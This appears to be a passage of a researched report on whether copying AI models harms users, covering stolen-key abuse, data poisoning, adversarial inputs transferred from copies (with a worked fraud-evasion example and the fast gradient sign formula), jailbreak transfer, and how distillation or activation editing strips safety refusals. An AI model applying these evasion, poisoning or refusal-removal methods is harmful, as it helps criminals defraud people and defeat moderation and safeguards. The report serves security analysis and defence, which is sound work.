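Copying a model can make the service less available to ordinary subscribers if the provider responds by tightening everyone's limits. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions, partly because some people were sharing accounts or reselling access, which it said was affecting performance for other users. It did not say that any of these people were distilling Claude.

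### Stolen keys and exhausted quotas

Some copiers and resellers may avoid paying by using a stolen API key, so the provider bills the key's owner. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

Brucato's *LLMjacking*, written for the security company Sysdig in 2024, described an early version of this attack, in which thieves used stolen cloud credentials to reach language models. The attack could cost the account owner up to $46,000 a day and prevent them from using the models. Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the possible cost to more than $100,000 a day for an expensive model such as Claude 3 Opus.

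Actual bills have since reached that level. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Mandiant as saying that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and totalled $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves.

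Criminals sell this access. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) reports that one service, Jet Night, offers an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. In one incident, an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls for Jet Night in under eight hours. That is at least 17 calls a second, close to the average rate of Alibaba's larger campaign. The provider could spread Alibaba's requests across its whole service, but the owners of the stolen keys had to pay for Jet Night's calls.

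The owners may also lose access. Providers commonly limit how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute, and everyone using the account's keys shares that limit. A thief who makes 500,000 calls in eight hours is making more than 1,000 a minute. If all of them go through one account with a limit of 1,000 requests per minute, the provider will start refusing the owner's requests. The owner's chatbot or fraud checks may then stop, even though the service is working normally for everyone else.

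Prepaid credit can run out in the same way. Heaton describes an experiment in which researchers at Stony Brook University hid working keys in 300 decoy software packages. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks before somebody spent the balance in under 24 hours. The researchers suspect that thieves had tested and resold the keys before a buyer used them. A business in that position would have lost only what it had prepaid, but its software would have stopped until it added more credit.

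Stopping the theft can cause a further interruption. The owner has to cancel the stolen key, and any program that still uses it will fail until somebody installs a new one. A provider that notices the abuse first may suspend the whole account. Jet Night has admitted to outages of its own, which Google thinks happen when victims discover the theft and cancel their keys.

Owners do not always find out quickly. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers connected stolen credentials to a reseller's system within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Attackers who control a privileged account can also remove its spending limits and switch off its alerts. Victims are unlikely to recover the money, and Unit 42 warns that the cost could bankrupt a small business.

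### Were the thieves copying models?

Most of the documented thefts have other explanations. Sysdig found that some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people whom providers had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries. Mandiant's cases involved criminals seeking money, and Jet Night sells cheap access to anyone who wants it. Heaton reports that in a campaign Amazon observed in late 2026, criminals' AI agents used stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys.

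The resale market is large enough to hide a lot of copying. Truesec, a security company, cites an operation with almost 33,000 internet addresses running software that distributes and resells access to AI subscriptions. Unit 42 says such resellers can generate tens of millions of calls a day, at least several times Alibaba's peak. It adds that states could use these resellers to train their own models cheaply, but identifies no case of this. Many of the resellers' customers are just programmers looking for a discount.

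ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) provides the most direct link to distillation. It says the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in September used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. This evidence is third-hand, because ClawBeat was summarising a news article about Anthropic's report. The summary does not say whose keys the copiers used, how much the owners had to pay or whether they lost access.

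If the copiers did use stolen keys, their campaigns harmed the customers who owned those keys as well as the developer. But the theft caused the customers' losses, which would have been just as large if the thieves had sold the same access to programmers.

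## Can a copy be used to make the original give wrong answers?

Copying a model does not alone compromise its integrity, because queries do not change its weights. The bank's fraud model gives a shop's payment the same score whether a rival has sent it no queries or 50,000. A provider may alter its answers to accounts it suspects of copying, but then the provider is making the change.

A copy can, however, help its owner find inputs that the original gets wrong. The fraud ring wanted a copy of the bank's model for this purpose. The disguised payments the ring sends afterwards harm integrity, although the copying itself does not.

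### Services that learn from their queries

Copying can directly affect the original model's integrity if the service retrains on the queries it receives. Fraud detectors need regular retraining because fraud patterns change, as Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) note in *FRAUD-RLA*.

Suppose the bank adds every payment it scores to its training data and counts a payment as genuine if no cardholder disputes it within a month. The rival's 50,000 payments are invented, so nobody will dispute them. The bank would train its next model to treat all of them as genuine, including any that look like fraud. Among 50 million real payments they might make little difference. But Jagielski and Papernot say that copiers often choose queries their own model is unsure about, so the invented payments could cluster around the borderline cases where the bank's model is easiest to shift.

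The rival would do this damage by accident. Doing it on purpose is called poisoning. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) distinguish poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker doesn't change the model but looks for inputs it already gets wrong. An attacker can prepare either attack on a surrogate, a copy used as a practice target. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) uses surrogates to attack both a malware classifier and the monitor that checks whether incoming files still resemble the training data. A provider can avoid the accidental damage by keeping unverified queries out of its training data.

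### Why an input that fools the copy may fool the original

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. For instance, a driver would still recognise an altered photograph of a stop sign, but a car's software might classify it as a yield sign.

The attacker needs to know which alterations change the answer most, and anyone who has the weights can calculate this. The fraud ring has recovered the bank's formula:

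z = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 2

Here x₁ is the amount in hundreds of dollars, and x₂ is 1 for a new delivery address and 0 for a known one. Suppose the bank blocks a payment when z is zero or more, which means a fraud probability of at least 50%. The ring can then take just under $100 at a time with a new address, or just under $400 with a known one. The formula shows that finding a known address is worth more to the ring than trimming the amount.

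An image classifier has thousands of inputs, one or more for each pixel, but the calculation is similar. A standard method, the fast gradient sign method, changes them all at once:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the model's loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with each pixel's value. The method changes every pixel's value by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

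A provider does not reveal these responses, so the attacker calculates them on the copy. The attacker can also practise on the copy as much as they like without the provider seeing. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, compares stolen models to "training ranges" for this reason. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, calls such a practice target a proxy model.

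Fidelity, the copy's agreement with the original, matters more here than accuracy. Suppose the ring's copy is slightly wrong and multiplies the amount by 0.4 rather than 0.5. The copy accepts payments of up to $500 to a known address, while the bank blocks them at $400 and above. The copy would accept a $480 payment that the bank would block, but both would accept one of $350. The ring can allow for errors in its copy by keeping payments well below the copy's limit, though it then steals less each time.

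If the copy gives the same answer as the original on every input, any input that fools one will also fool the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that this guarantee covers only changes to the input. An attack that alters the numbers inside one network will usually fail on the other, because the two can reach identical answers through different internal calculations.

An adversarial image that fools a distilled copy is not guaranteed to fool the original. When Jagielski and colleagues did repeated training runs, the resulting models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images but on only 67.1% of adversarial ones.

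Attacks often transfer between imperfectly matched models anyway. One explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same features, including faint patterns that people don't notice. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), this would explain why attacks transfer even between models of different types. Demontis and colleagues say transfer also depends on how vulnerable the original is and how complex the surrogate is. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) found that attacks transfer much less well when the two models learned from different proportions of each class, as might happen if a fraud ring trained its copy on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments.

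### Early attacks on commercial services

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider could make a commercial service give wrong answers after seeing only its labels, not probabilities. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, which automatically trained a model that was right about 95% of the time. They could not see the model's weights or design.

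To copy MetaMind's model, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind label them and trained a first, crude copy. They then altered each image in a way that strongly affected the copy's answer, had MetaMind label the new images and trained the copy again. Each round doubled the number of images, which reached 6,400 after six rounds. The copy classified only 67% of standard test digits correctly. Even so, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial images that the researchers made with it. When they made adversarial images with a second copy, which started from 150 standard test images, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.2% of them.

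The team also trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services and copied each with 800 queries. Amazon's model misclassified 96.2% of the adversarial images made using the copies, and Google's misclassified 88.9%. With 2,000 queries and a better way of choosing them, the figure for Google rose to 97.7%.

The researchers found no strong link between a copy's accuracy and its value to an attacker. In a test on traffic signs, a copy that was right 60% of the time worked at least as well as two copies that were right 71% of the time. A copy's value depended on whether its answers changed at roughly the same points as the original's.

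These were easy targets by later standards. The images were small and greyscale, and the researchers changed each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. People can see changes that large but can still read the images. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts and informed all three companies.

They also tested a defence on their own model by including adversarial images in its training. When the training images had changes as large as the attacker's, only 1.3% of the attacks prepared on a copy succeeded. When the changes were half that size, 38.5% succeeded, compared with 10.1% of attacks calculated on the defended model itself. The weaker defence hid which changes would fool the model but left it vulnerable to them, and the copy revealed them. An attacker with access to both the original and a copy can therefore do better by preparing attacks on the copy.

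Language was a harder target. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) copied the English-to-German translators of Google, Bing and Systran by collecting their translations of about 4.5 million sentences. The paper estimated that this data could cost as little as $10. Each copy scored within 0.6 points of its original on news text, using BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

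The team then changed a few words or word fragments in each of 200 sentences, aiming to turn one word of the German translation into its opposite. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Service | Sentences that fooled the copy | Share of those that also fooled the original | Share of all 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
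| Systran | 77% | 23% | 18% |

In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made the German translation give the temperature as a mild 22°C. Attacks with less specific aims could work more often. The researchers found a string of words that made Bing omit whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test sentences.

Wallace and colleagues also found that attacks could work without a copy, though much less often. They prepared attacks on a translation model that they had trained on public data without querying Google. These attacks worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half the rate for attacks prepared on the copy. In a separate laboratory test, attacks transferred from a copy to its original 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained independently on different halves of the same data.

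### Do attackers still need a copy?

Some attacks make the original model give wrong answers without using a copy. Oliynyk and colleagues describe methods that send altered inputs directly to the original and use its answers to estimate which way to change the inputs next. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the provider receives every attempt.

Attackers can now fool models that read images without having a copy of the original or practicing on it. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three openly available image models to alter photographs, then showed the photographs to 10 commercial AI models. They wanted each model to describe a picture chosen in advance instead of the photograph it was shown. They counted an attempt as successful if an automatic judge rated the description more than 50% similar to the model's description of the chosen picture.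 The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1.

The 2020 survey reported that attacks aimed at a specific wrong answer rarely transfer. Nie and colleagues' results show that this is no longer true for images. The researchers did not test copies distilled from the commercial models. Such a copy might work even better, but an attacker who already succeeds three times out of four has little reason to pay for one. The success rate across six of the models fell to 47.7% when the researchers halved the maximum change to each pixel. Asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high level of reasoning.

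For text, the evidence that copying a model helps attackers fool the original is more direct. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) argued that it does for services built on BERT, an older language model. With more recent models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that distilling a student from a teacher made prompts that bypass the student's safeguards more likely to work on the teacher too.

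Neither finding shows how useful the large, general copies made by commercial rivals would be for practising attacks on the original. Model Leeching, one of the six attacks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, was designed with such practice in mind, and its final stage, according to *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), is to search the copy for weaknesses to exploit. Model Leeching's low fidelity score in the benchmark may understate how useful it is for practice, because the benchmark compared long, open-ended answers, while Model Leeching copies a model's performance on one specific task.

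### Virus scanners, content moderation and fraud checks

Tricking a model into giving wrong answers harms other people when they rely on its judgment of something the attacker sent, as with malware and spam filters, content moderation and fraud checks. An attacker who tricks a chatbot into answering a private question wrongly mostly misleads himself. Machine translation can also harm others if the attacker posts a message that they read in translation. Wallace and colleagues cite an accidental case in which a man was arrested after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them".

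The best recent evidence that a copy can help attackers fool the original comes from antivirus software. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of 11 products, including Windows Defender and Kaspersky, that agreed with the originals on 97.4% of files. Even so, two general evasion methods guided only by the copies' verdicts got just 9% and 21% of malicious files past the products. When the researchers also used what the copies had learned about the reasons for each product's verdicts, the figure rose to 84%.

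The copies could also help an attacker cause false alarms. The researchers made nine of the 11 products flag harmless programs as malicious, with an average success rate of 81% across those nine. If a scanner flagged a company's legitimate software, the company could lose customers and its users could be left without a program they needed.

Updates did not quickly make the copies obsolete. For the seven products that the team could follow over time, average agreement fell from 97.5% to 95.9% in seven months. However, the experiments covered only the scanning of stored files. Antivirus products also watch how programs behave when they run, so a file that passes the scan may still be detected later.

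The attack by Nie and colleagues fooled content moderation models without copying them. They asked two commercial models to identify original and altered pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the original pictures but only 9.1% of the altered ones, and Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A platform that relied on either model alone would have let through more than 90% of the altered pictures.

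Fraud detection is less straightforward. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered fraudulent card payments until a logistic regression model caught 56% of frauds instead of 92%. They report that the altered payments also misled a random forest, a different kind of model trained on the same data. But the public dataset contained only 492 frauds, about 98 of them in the test set, and the researchers had full access to the first model. A real fraudster can choose a payment's amount, but most of the numbers the researchers altered were anonymous statistical combinations of its details, which a fraudster can't set directly.

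Lunghi and colleagues consider surrogate attacks, which rely on a copy of the model, "extremely hard to apply" to card fraud. A criminal would need a large set of payments already labelled as fraudulent or genuine, which banks do not publish. The detector's decisions also depend on the card's past use, which a thief usually can't see. Every test on the live system is a real payment with a stolen card, and the bank may then block the card. The researchers propose an attack that doesn't use a copy and instead learns from its successes and failures as it goes.

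The bank in our example is more exposed because it sells its scores. A fraud ring that opens an account as a shop can submit as many invented payments as it likes without using up a stolen card. It can then use the scores as the labels it would otherwise lack for training a copy. The ring may still not know the history of the cards it later uses.

### When copying is the first step

A criminal can use an adversarial input to make a model give a shop the wrong answer about whether a payment is fraudulent. Papernot and colleagues call this an attack on "output integrity", which seems the right description for anyone who depends on the output. The input doesn't change the model's weights or anything else that belongs to the provider, and the model processes it as it would any other.

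Copying becomes the first step in such an attack when the attacker wants to get something past the original and a copy makes that easier. The antivirus experiments and the fraud ring both meet these conditions. The image attacks no longer include a copying step, so stopping every copier would not make a provider's moderation any harder to fool. The provider would help its users more by making the model harder to mislead, as Papernot and colleagues did when they cut the attack's success rate to 1.3%.

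A competitor's attack ends once it has the copy. The bank's rival gains nothing when the bank's customers receive bad scores. The laboratories that Anthropic accused wanted coding, reasoning and tool use abilities, which they could build into their own models without misleading Claude's other users. Google's statement that copying does not threaten integrity is correct for these copiers but not for ones like the fraud ring. Both kinds may send the same queries, so a provider can't tell from the traffic alone which kind it faces.

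## Does a copied model endanger the people who use it, or the public?

The fraud ring's copy harmed people by helping the ring deceive the original. A copy can also cause harm directly, by helping with things the original would refuse to do. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. It warns that the danger multiplies if the copier releases the model openly. The White House memo of April 2026, quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*, says distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that copies keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the original's safety training. Neither Anthropic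 nor the Forum gives test results to support these claims.

Any such harm arises outside the original service. Someone who uses a copy of Claude to write malware doesn't read the conversations of Claude's customers, change Claude's answers or use up its capacity. Google could therefore be right about all three security properties even if copying made the public less safe.

Copying a model puts its users or the public at greater risk only if the copy gains a dangerous ability from the original and lacks the safeguards that restrict that ability. Even then, copying makes no difference if the copier would have built an equally dangerous model anyway.

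### Does the dangerous ability reach the copy?

The abilities that copiers want for business can also be dangerous. A model that is good at finding and fixing software faults can also help someone exploit them. All three February campaigns that Anthropic described targeted reasoning or coding skills, though none involved asking Claude for weapons or malware.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful test case because the US government says Moonshot trained it on data from Claude Fable 5. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest openly released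 model at such tasks. But K3 never managed to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

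The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain the gap. This could be because filters on the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, so a copier would collect few examples of successful attacks. The two institutes turned those filters off when they measured the American models' abilities. The original's safeguards may therefore limit what a copy learns, even if the copy doesn't inherit them. However, Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training K3 on hacking tasks.

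### Which safeguards could a copy inherit?

A distilled copy can't inherit all of a provider's safeguards. Filters are usually separate programs that check requests and answers, and account rules are part of how the company runs its service. Even someone who stole the exact weights would get neither. The only safeguard a copy can learn from the original model's answers is the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

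A student model can most easily learn to refuse requests from examples of refusals. A copier who asks only about maths and programming will collect few of these and has an obvious reason to discard them. If the copier keeps them, the student may learn to refuse fairly easily, since refusing is closer to the style that students picked up in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* than to the knowledge they failed to pick up.

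### A medical model and its copy

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) most directly tests whether refusals survive copying. Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, an openly available medical model, which they treated as a service that returned only text. They then trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 of the answers, which took 16 hours on one graphics processor. They put the cost at about $12.

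To measure safety, the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests in ten categories, including self-harm, drug misuse, forged medical documents and biological weapons. They had another language model generate 5,000 more. Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, labeled each reply safe or unsafe.

| Model | Answered instead of refusing (50 requests) | Unsafe replies (50 requests) | Unsafe replies (5,000 requests) |
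|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron, the teacher | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 after training, the student | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that Meditron's medical skill passed to the student model but its safety training did not. They also used an automatic search to reword 100 harmful requests until the requests worked better on Meditron. The student gave unsafe replies to all 100.

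The teacher was a poor example of a safe model, since 66% of its replies to the 50 requests were scored as unsafe. It was also scored as refusing 86% of the requests, so at least 26 replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. At least one of the two measures is probably unreliable.

Much of the student's failure to refuse comes from the original Llama model, which already answered 78% of the requests. But something in the training made the model less safe, raising the share of unsafe replies from 46% to 86%. The verdicts on the two versions differed for 22 requests, so 21 replies must have gone from safe to unsafe and one from unsafe to safe.

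Distillation may not have caused the increase in unsafe replies. Before this training, the Llama model may have given many vague or unhelpful replies that the classifier considered safe, and training on thousands of direct answers to medical questions could have taught it to answer harmful questions just as directly. The researchers didn't train the same model on medical answers written by people, which would have tested this explanation. A student trained on 5,000 of Meditron's answers gave unsafe replies to 76% of the 50 requests, and one trained on 10,000 did so for 86%, but more training on human answers might have had the same effect.

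It is also doubtful that the student acquired much of Meditron's skill. In the main comparison, the student scored 0.42 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning to Meditron, lower than the untrained Llama model's 0.50. On a second measure, the student scored only slightly higher than the untrained model, 0.35 against 0.32. The paper's discussion reports a higher similarity to the teacher, but its figures match those comparing the student with the untrained Llama model. Jahan and Sun report no medical exam scores for the student.

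### Ordinary training also weakens refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, made the kind of comparison that the medical study lacks. They took three small assistants that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them on about 15,000 harmless instructions. One version of each assistant learned only from the answers supplied with the instructions, while the other also learned from the output probabilities of a larger model in the same family. The table shows how often each assistant complied with harmful requests in two standard tests.

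| Student and test | Before training | After ordinary training | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Distillation and ordinary training both weakened refusals in every case, although none of the training data was harmful. Distillation weakened them clearly more for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench, but the differences elsewhere were small. Much of the apparent loss of safeguards from copying may therefore be a general effect of further training.

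The figures above come from training in each model's usual chat format, which uses special markers to show who is speaking. When the researchers left the markers out, distillation raised Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench only to 19.2%, instead of 51.4%. Llama's compliance on HarmBench still rose to 29.8%, and the models trained this way improved less at following ordinary instructions. A copier who wanted to preserve refusals could therefore reduce the damage by leaving out the markers, but might get a less useful model.

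These students learned from their teachers' probabilities, which people who copy commercial models rarely get. The experiment also began with assistants that already refused most of the harmful requests. A base model that hasn't been trained as an assistant refuses fewer requests to begin with, so the safety of a copy built from one depends mainly on what the copier teaches it.

### Students can learn to refuse

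Other experiments have deliberately passed refusals from one model to another. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered so heavily that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned safer behaviour without learning to refuse harmless requests. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 became 25.3% safer after training on safety data from a Qwen model, but its reasoning got noticeably worse, which gives a commercial copier a reason to skip this training.

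Student models may learn some refusal patterns from their teacher even when nobody is trying to transfer them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. For some requests, the first sentence of the model's reasoning largely determined whether it would refuse. The same opening sentences had similar effects in a Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning, which suggests that both models learned the pattern from R1.

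Distillation can affect other parts of safe behaviour differently from refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary assistants. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But in one attack test, they leaked private information in 49.7% of attempts, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary assistants.

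Training on refusals can also backfire. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, hoping to make the models safer in languages other than English. The training made them less safe instead, as they report in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*.

Copying can therefore preserve, weaken or strengthen a student model's safeguards, depending on the student's starting point and the training data. Anthropic's claim that copied models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards is a reasonable guess about a copier who collects only useful answers, but losing safeguards isn't inherent to distillation.

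### Traits hidden in harmless data

A copied model may also pick up unwanted behaviour that is not visible in the answers used to train it. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from training data unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. A copier who checks every answer for harmful content might therefore still miss the problem.

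König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how strongly this affects refusals. They identified the internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in a Llama model and a Qwen model, and subtracted it while the models were writing so that they refused less often. They then collected each weakened model's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. The table shows how often the weakened teachers and their students gave unsafe replies to 100 harmful requests.

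| Strength of the weakening | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

To compare the models, the researchers calculated what share of the teacher's decline passed to the student:

τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

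The control student was trained on the normal teacher's answers. For Qwen at the greatest strength, τ is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student acquired about three-fifths of the teacher's decline. The highest value for Llama was 0.32, and almost nothing transferred until the teacher was badly compromised. The Llama result at the greatest strength is less reliable because 19% of the teacher's outputs were garbled.

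The control students gave unsafe replies only slightly more often than their teachers. Training on harmless answers from an intact model therefore weakened refusals only a little when the student started as the same model. This is an easy case, because the answers closely resembled what the student would have written without the training.

The transfer of hidden traits appears to depend on that shared starting point. König and colleagues note that earlier work suggests subliminal learning may fail between fundamentally different models, so they limit their findings to students from the teacher's family. Those findings don't cover a Chinese laboratory that trains its own base model on Claude's answers. Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, probably wouldn't reach that model through subliminal learning.

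Some evidence suggests that more visible traits can pass between model families. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes earlier work in which a student trained on 1,000 answers from another model could start claiming to be that model. In 36 further experiments, one model wrote answers while imitating another, and the students tended to identify with the model that wrote the text. The cause is less certain, but the students may simply have recognised the writer's style, which is visible in the answers even if a person wouldn't notice it.

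Subliminal learning becomes a more realistic danger once the first copy exists. If a laboratory's main model has weak safeguards, smaller versions that it distils from the same starting model could inherit the weakness through harmless data. König and colleagues tested only one round of distillation, so it is unknown whether the effect would build up over several.

### Would the copier's model have lacked safeguards anyway?

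A developer that copies another company's model still decides how its model will behave. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude's replies to teach its models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, so it evidently could train a model to decline requests. If a developer chooses not to do the same for hacking or biology, the missing safeguards are mostly a result of that choice.

In US government tests for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software and didn't state a malicious purpose. UK AISI and CAISI likewise found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting such attacks.

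GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test, which came from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse all three Chinese developers of distilling American models. The differences between their models would be harder to explain if distillation were the main cause of weak safeguards.

The comparison with the American models is uneven too. CAISI tested those models with the filters their public versions use. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, because people who download them would normally run them that way. The tests are good evidence of what a user can get from each model, but they don't show whether distillation caused the difference. The Chinese models might have been just as permissive if their developers had never used Claude or GPT. A fairer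 comparison would include an American open model without filters and a similar Chinese model whose developer had not copied another company's model.

Whether a copied model is openly released matters more for misuse than whether it kept the original's refusals. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. One method is to suppress the internal activity behind refusals, much as König and colleagues did. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that this worked less cleanly in reasoning models and damaged their general abilities, but still made them comply with more harmful requests. So even if Kimi K3 had inherited all of Claude's refusals, a determined criminal could have removed many of them after Moonshot published the weights.

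Anthropic also warns that foreign governments could use copied abilities for surveillance, disinformation and cyberattacks. A government that controls a model can decide what the model refuses, so inherited safeguards would do little to prevent this either. In both cases, copying adds to the danger mainly by making the model more capable or available sooner. Nobody has measured how much Claude's answers improved these models, so the amount of added danger is unknown.

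### Who bears the harm

The first people at risk are those who use the copy. In the medical study, the researchers asked both models to recommend the drug ivermectin for COVID-19 at ten times the normal dose. Meditron replied that the drug wasn't approved for this and that high doses could be toxic, while the student called the treatment safe and effective. A patient who used the student through a cheap health app might not know that it was a copy, or that the original would have given a warning.

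Other victims may never use either model. If a criminal uses Kimi K3 to break into a company's network, the company and the people whose data it holds are harmed. Their risk depends on K3's abilities, how easily criminals can get it, and how well the company protects its network.

Customers of the original model face no special risk from this kind of misuse. Someone using Kimi could attack a hospital that uses Claude, but the hospital would be in the same danger without a Claude account. Google's reassurance about "average users" is therefore sound for these harms if it means users of the original service, but it doesn't cover users of the copy or the hospital's patients.

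## How do security frameworks and governments classify these attacks?

A security team that discovers model copying will usually look it up in a published catalogue of attacks, and the entry can decide which colleagues deal with the problem. The main catalogues classify copying very differently. NIST treats it as a loss of privacy, MITRE as a way of stealing data, and OWASP as a result of letting customers use too much of a service. The US government treats it as a threat to the country's lead in AI. These classifications show whose losses each organization had in mind, but they don't measure how much harm an attack does, so they can't prove or refute Google's statement about average users.

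### NIST: an attack on the model's confidentiality

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goal. NIST published it as voluntary guidance to give AI researchers and security staff a common vocabulary. Its three main headings are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For models that generate text or images, it adds misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on a model.

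NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy compromise. The other attacks in that category concern training data, and include membership inference and property inference, which estimates a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of a hospital's patients who had a certain disease. NIST explains that specialists in attacks on AI tend to use "privacy" for both the secrecy of a model and the privacy of people in its training data, while traditional security catalogues use "confidentiality". In ordinary security terms, NIST therefore regards extraction as an attack on the model's confidentiality, as Jagielski and Papernot did.

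In a footnote, NIST describes the privacy violation in model extraction as a loss of confidential information about the model. The leak may also count as a privacy event for individuals if it leads to identity theft or exposes their sensitive data. The main text discusses cloud providers that train large models on proprietary data and want to keep the design and parameters secret.

It is less clear whether NIST's definition covers distillation. NIST's glossary defines model extraction as a privacy attack that reveals details of a model's architecture or parameters, and distillation recovers neither. The attack in which Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models fits the definition exactly, and NIST cites it.

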